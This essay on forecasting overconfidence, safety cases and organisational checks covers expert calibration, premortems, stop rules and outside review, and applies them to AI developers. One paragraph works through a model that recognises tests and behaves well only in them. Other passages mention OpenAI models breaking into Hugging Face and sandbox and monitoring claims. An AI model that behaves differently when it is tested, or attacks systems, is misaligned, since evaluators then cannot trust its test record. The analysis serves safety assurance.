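The assessor's confidence is a forecast, and engineers are often too sure of their forecasts. If an assessor claims 99 per cent confidence when only 90 per cent is justified, the bound is nearly ten times too low before the system enters use. After 50 demands without a failure, it is only about 2.2 times too low. This is a good reason to introduce a new system in small numbers and watch it closely, if the early demands resemble the later ones.

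### Precursors and tested experts

Close monitoring can also detect precursors, events that could lead to an accident but usually do not. The accident rate is the frequency of the precursor multiplied by the chance that it turns into an accident. Precursors happen more often than accidents, so an organisation can estimate their frequency from far less experience.

This method would have given NASA a clear warning about the Space Shuttle's foam. If the left foam ramp came off on about 10 per cent of flights, as investigators later estimated, and one loss in five would destroy the vehicle, the risk from this cause alone was one in 50 per flight. To keep that risk down to management's old figure of one in 100,000, no more than one ramp loss in 10,000 could have been fatal. Four safe landings were too few to show that the fraction was that low.

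The calculation covers only the precursors that people recognise and record. It also requires an estimate of how often each one would lead to an accident, and when tests cannot provide that estimate, the organisation has to rely on experts.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke devised a method of weighting experts by their accuracy. Each expert gives ranges for the quantity of interest and for a set of other quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true values about as often as their stated confidence implies, and if their ranges are narrower. Suppose one expert's 90 per cent ranges contain only five of ten true values. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 600 tries, so this expert should get almost no weight.

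The method rewards demonstrated accuracy instead of seniority or confidence, so it is attractive where optimism is a problem. But it works only if accuracy on the test questions carries over to the real one. Nobody can score an expert directly on failures that happen once in a million demands, and skill at predicting valve repairs may not extend to them. Bishop and colleagues, who cite a survey by Cooke, still described eliciting experts' beliefs as a difficult area. An AI developer could at least score its staff on forecasts that resolve within months, such as how a new model will perform on a hacking test, before relying on their judgment about rarer dangers.

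### Safety cases that have to answer objections

A numerical estimate of the doubt about a safety case is of little use if nobody has looked for flaws in the case. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases in which critics list "defeaters", reasons why a claim or its evidence might be wrong, which the case's authors must answer. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence in a case by its logic, its probabilities, how well it stands up to challenge and the risks that remain. Searching for defeaters directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because it gives someone the job of proving the case's authors wrong.

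Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. Its two main claims were that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of novel attacks.

Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of this case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total 4.9 per cent. With only 95 per cent confidence in each component, they would have had about 70 per cent confidence in the conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky's builders overlooked how small doubts add up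 when they dismissed each possible delay one at a time.

Even 95 per cent confidence in a safety case is modest for a catastrophic risk. On the most cautious bound, the remaining 5 per cent doubt means that developers cannot claim a probability of failure below one in 20. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components, especially those that concern future events, and a full safety case has many more components. They add that confidence could be higher if several different arguments supported the same claim.

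They also tested having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, which is harder with human experts. But an estimate can be repeatable and still wrong, and language models may share blind spots, so a developer should also score this panel on questions with known answers.

The list of objections may be the more immediate benefit. Barrett and colleagues recommend including critics from outside the company and ranking the objections, or defeaters, by how much they affect the argument, how likely they are to be right and how much work they would take to resolve. They conclude that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even if the final number is not credible. That is plausible, but one worked example cannot show that the method finds more serious faults than an ordinary review.

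Developers also cannot rely indefinitely on the argument that a system is unable to do harm. Once a model is capable of serious attacks, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were, its developer has to argue that controls will contain it or that it can be trusted not to attack.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of the decision to deploy a system. But an argument about how customers will use a finished model does not cover what an unfinished one might do in a test with its safeguards off. A developer could require a separate safety case before a training run continues, with claims about the sandbox, the monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts. If nobody could defend those claims, the run would stop by default.

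### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. If a model refuses all of 10,000 independent harmful requests, the developer can claim a failure rate below about one in 3,300. But if the requests were 100 rewordings of each of 100 ideas, and the model treats every rewording of an idea alike, the developer has effectively run 100 trials and can claim only a rate below 3 per cent. Attackers also search for requests that work, so a random sample of requests is a poor guide to what they will find.

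Each round of training also produces a new model that the old tests did not examine. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a developer's record of safe models is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the success rate and sees n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe models, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90 per cent. This may be too high, because it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, while developers usually build it to do things the old ones could not.

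A model that can detect when it is being tested undermines the evidence in another way. Suppose a model misbehaves on one real task in 100, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only one test in 1,000. Three hundred clean tests would normally support a failure rate below 1 per cent, because a model that failed 1 per cent of tests would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. This model would pass them all about 74 per cent of the time. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal the misbehaviour, unless the model recognised every test.

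AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because people use their products so much. A model that handles a million conversations a day reaches three million in three days. If the developer sees no failures in that time, the data support a failure rate below one in a million, provided the conversations are independent and the developer notices every failure. If it notices only one failure in ten, the bound is ten times higher. A developer can therefore learn quickly about frequent, visible failures as long as it doesn't change the model. If it releases a new version every two months, it has to restart the count each time.

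## Which organisational measures reduce bias and misrepresentation?

Better forecasting methods do little to prevent deception by people who benefit from an inaccurate forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend countering deception with transparency, accountability and better incentives. An organisation that cannot tell whether optimism or deception is distorting its forecasts needs measures against both.

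### Assuming that the project has failed

In a premortem, a leader briefs the team on a plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

*The premortem*, a review of the research, retells an example from Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique. During a premortem on military planning software, a team member who had said little until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem can bring out knowledge that people keep to themselves out of politeness or caution, but someone who is hiding a problem for gain can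 write down other reasons for the imagined failure.

Advocates of premortems often misquote the best-known evidence for them. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's 1989 study found that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's 2007 Harvard Business Review article, *Performing a project premortem*, claims instead that people became 30 per cent better at finding the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had already happened. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a pre mortem* misstates the result further, as a 30 per cent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

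Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Both changes could be reasonable, but lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident before, which can't be checked because the plan was hypothetical and had no outcome.

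Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found that the exercise lowered confidence among 53 students assessing a response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they found no significant difference between people who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

In the most relevant test for engineering, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel that did not know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams also more often identified dangers that people had missed in the real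 project behind the exercise. These results are encouraging, but they come from only about 17 to 25 teams, all working on the same case.

A premortem may also encourage excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident, particularly compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did no more to improve their results. An engineering team might list a strike and a bankrupt supplier and leave its plan unchanged. The leader could reduce this risk by asking what the team could have done about each cause.

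### Scoring forecasts

An organisation can find out whether its staff are overconfident only if they make forecasts that can be checked against outcomes. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* recommends asking for statements such as "a 75% chance the project is delivered on time", then telling people how often their forecasts came true. It cites a review that found that events people rated 90 per cent likely tended to happen only 75 per cent of the time. Experience may not reduce overconfidence, since one study found that civil servants became more overconfident the longer they served.

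The Brier score is commonly used to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer gives each of 20 projects a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, and 15 do. Her average score is 0.21. If she had said 75 per cent each time, it would have been about 0.19. If her 90 per cent estimates were accurate, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of 15 or fewer projects finishing on time, so 20 forecasts are enough to give a useful warning of overconfidence.

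The score encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster has nothing larger at stake. Suppose the company deducts £2,000 multiplied by the score from a manager's bonus. If she believes the chance of success is 75 per cent but reports 90 per cent, the exaggeration reduces her bonus by an average of only £45 (£2,000 × 0.15²). She will accept that loss if the higher figure gets her project approved. A manager can also improve her score by making easy forecasts or by declaring an unfinished project complete. Someone outside the project should therefore choose the questions and decide whether the forecasts came true.

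### Deciding in advance when to stop

People find it harder to abandon a project once they have spent money on it. In an experiment that the OECD describes, 2,053 development professionals at the World Bank and 825 at Britain's Department for International Development considered a $500 million biodiversity project. A new dam on the site meant that any further spending would be worthless. When 30 per cent of the money had been spent, 40 per cent of participants chose to invest the rest, compared with 49 per cent when 70 per cent had been spent. The money already spent accounts for the nine-point rise, but officials may keep bad projects going for other reasons too, since 40 per cent continued even when less had been spent.

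An organisation can set a stop condition, which is a result that would end the project, before anyone has invested much in it. The reactor company could run 3,000 simulated demands on its new shutdown system and halt the project if the system fails too many times. The right threshold depends on how bad the company thinks it would be to halt the project when the system is reliable enough, compared with continuing when it isn't.

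| Rule for 3,000 simulated demands | Chance of stopping a system that fails once in 10,000 | Chance of stopping a system that fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one or more failures | 26% | 95% |
| Stop after two or more | 4% | 80% |
| Stop after three or more | 0.4% | 58% |

If the company chooses the rule after seeing two failures, a team that wants to continue will favour the last row.

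Britain's National Audit Office reported that formal decision points improved control of major projects. Sweden has three decision points before construction, but they have not prevented the lock-in of transport projects that Eliasson describes. The OECD points to "defensive bureaucracy", in which officials risk more by cancelling a useless project than by letting it continue. A stop condition is therefore stronger if work halts automatically unless a named person justifies continuing, although that person can still approve every request.

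Promoters can also make stopping impractical. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, had construction of the Sydney Opera House start before the drawings or funding were complete. According to a later premier, Cahill told his staff to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The building cost 102 million Australian dollars instead of the announced seven million. The architect's son told Flyvbjerg and colleagues that the announced budget was a political number, about an eighth of the real one.

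An organisation can also change a condition it has set for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. To prevent this, it would have to give an outsider control over any change.

### Outside review of estimates

Norway has outside reviewers check the initial cost estimates of infrastructure projects. Eliasson cites a 2015 study by Odeck and colleagues, which found that the scheme greatly reduced cost overruns, and a 2022 study by Welde and Klakegg, which reported similar experience. He counts outside review among the few remedies that researchers have shown to work. But another Norwegian reform, which introduced more competition into road building, also reduced overruns and delays, so it may explain some of the improvement credited to the reviewers, unless the studies separated the two effects.

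Review helps to address both optimism bias and misrepresentation. It gives sincere optimists a second opinion from someone less attached to the project, and it means that promoters who misstate the figures have to persuade someone who might check them. Review works less well if the reviewers start from the promoter's number. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe, estate agents visited a house and valued it using a ten-page booklet about the property and its neighbours. The researchers had randomly changed the asking price by up to 11 per cent in either direction. The agents' valuations followed the asking price, though they insisted that it had not influenced them. Reviewers should therefore make their own estimate before they see the official one.

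Analysts hired by a local government to review a project have reason to please the government, because they want to work on its next project. The body that funds the project should choose the reviewers instead, but it too may want the project to go ahead.

Review can also push estimates too high. If reviewers face consequences only when a project overruns, they have an incentive to approve a padded budget. Eliasson mentions an Italian study in which public authorities tended to overestimate how much money projects needed, but the projects still overran heavily during construction. He suggests that the large reserves may have left room for opportunism.

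Safety claims need a different kind of review, because nobody will learn the true failure rate soon. A red team, a group separate from the project that looks for faults in it, can list a plan's assumptions and rate each as supported, caveated or unsupported. Such a team might have questioned the assumption behind Boeing's battery estimate. The OECD notes that the evidence for red teams comes mainly from case studies.

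### Protecting people who report bad news

A safety engineer whose pay and promotion depend on the project manager takes a personal risk by delaying the project. Boeing's authorised representatives faced this pressure because they remained Boeing employees. Moving the engineer into a separate department removes it. But independent reviewers may still depend on the project for information, as NASA's senior reviewers did when they had to rely on the Shuttle project's own engineers. A project can also evade independent safety staff by consulting them too late to change the design.

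Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed, and the industry learns about near misses that would otherwise stay hidden.

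The safety benefit of protecting staff who report near misses is hard to measure, because the number of reports depends on both how dangerous flying is and how willing staff are to report. Suppose an airline has 100 near misses a year and its staff report 20. If protection persuades them to report 60, the airline's record will look three times as bad even though flying is no more dangerous. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count then has a reason to discourage reporting. The protection also applies mainly to individuals, so it gave Boeing no reason to tell the regulator what it knew about MCAS.

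### Making someone pay for a false estimate

Liability is meant to make concealment unprofitable. A company that cares only about money will conceal a problem if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If it would gain $300 million and sees a one-in-five chance of discovery, only a penalty above $1.5 billion will deter it. Boeing's total settlement over MCAS was larger, but it came after 346 people had died.

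Putting investors' money at risk does not guarantee an honest forecast. Eurotunnel, the private company behind the Channel Tunnel, told investors in 1987 that 10 per cent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The actual cost was twice the forecast. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns became known, then fell by two thirds, and later by two thirds again. An investor who sold at the peak tripled the original stake, while one who held on kept roughly a third of it. A lender that must hold the loan for decades has more reason to check the forecast than a shareholder who can sell.

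Liability also has little effect on sincere optimists, because they don't expect an accident and so don't expect to pay for one. It can even make them less informed, because a manager who fears a lawsuit may avoid ordering a test that could create an incriminating record. Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to investigate an obvious danger as negligence.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

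AI developers have begun to promise outside review. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

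A reviewer can correct a developer's judgment only if the reviewer is independent, sees the relevant evidence and can stop the work or have it stopped. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short on all three conditions. OpenAI chose the investigators and limited what they could examine, and they arrived after the harm was done. METR's later review at Anthropic had wider access, but it also began after the incidents.

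An evaluator who works inside a company could do better, since someone with access to both of the OpenAI teams that saw warnings in May and June might have connected those warnings. But evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and those who hope to be invited back have the same reason to be agreeable as a city's hired analysts. Fixed terms, payment through an independent body and a right to publish without the company's approval would all help keep evaluators independent.

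Under both the pledges and the accord, the companies still make the final decision. An evaluator who can publish may influence them, because a company that continues after a public warning will find it hard to claim later that it wasn't warned. But that influence depends on the company keeping its promise when the findings are unwelcome. A legal duty would be harder to abandon, provided a regulator had the expertise and the will to enforce it.

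### When caution costs too much

All these measures take time, and stopping good work has drawbacks. If the reactor company halts projects after a single failure, it will stop 26 per cent of systems that are as safe as the team claims. If the old shutdown system is worse than the new one, delaying the new one puts people at risk. A safety department that is held responsible for accidents but not for delays will tend to overlook this risk.

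Albert Hirschman's hiding hand is a more ambitious defence of optimism. If planners underestimate their own ingenuity, being realistic only about the difficulties would stop them from starting projects that would have succeeded. Flyvbjerg found this pattern in about a fifth of projects, but even those could have been justified without ignorance. The record of similar projects includes the benefits that ingenuity produced as well as the costs, so a planner who used the whole record would not need to underestimate the difficulties in order to start.

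Hirschman's argument also applies poorly to safety, because ingenuity can rescue a late project but cannot undo an explosion. Some optimism may still help a team to work hard, so the company could keep 14 months as the team's target but plan the reactor's start around the 20 months that earlier systems took. It should not be optimistic about the failure rate, and should watch whether the tight target leads the team to cut its testing short.

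The most serious practical objection to reviews is that they can become paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did. Requiring more reviews does not solve this, because a team can fill in a premortem template or attend a decision meeting without changing its mind. An organisation can test its reviewers by planting errors in some of the documents they check, then correcting those errors after the review. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors would miss five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so if the reviewers miss all five, their approval gives little assurance that the real documents are sound.
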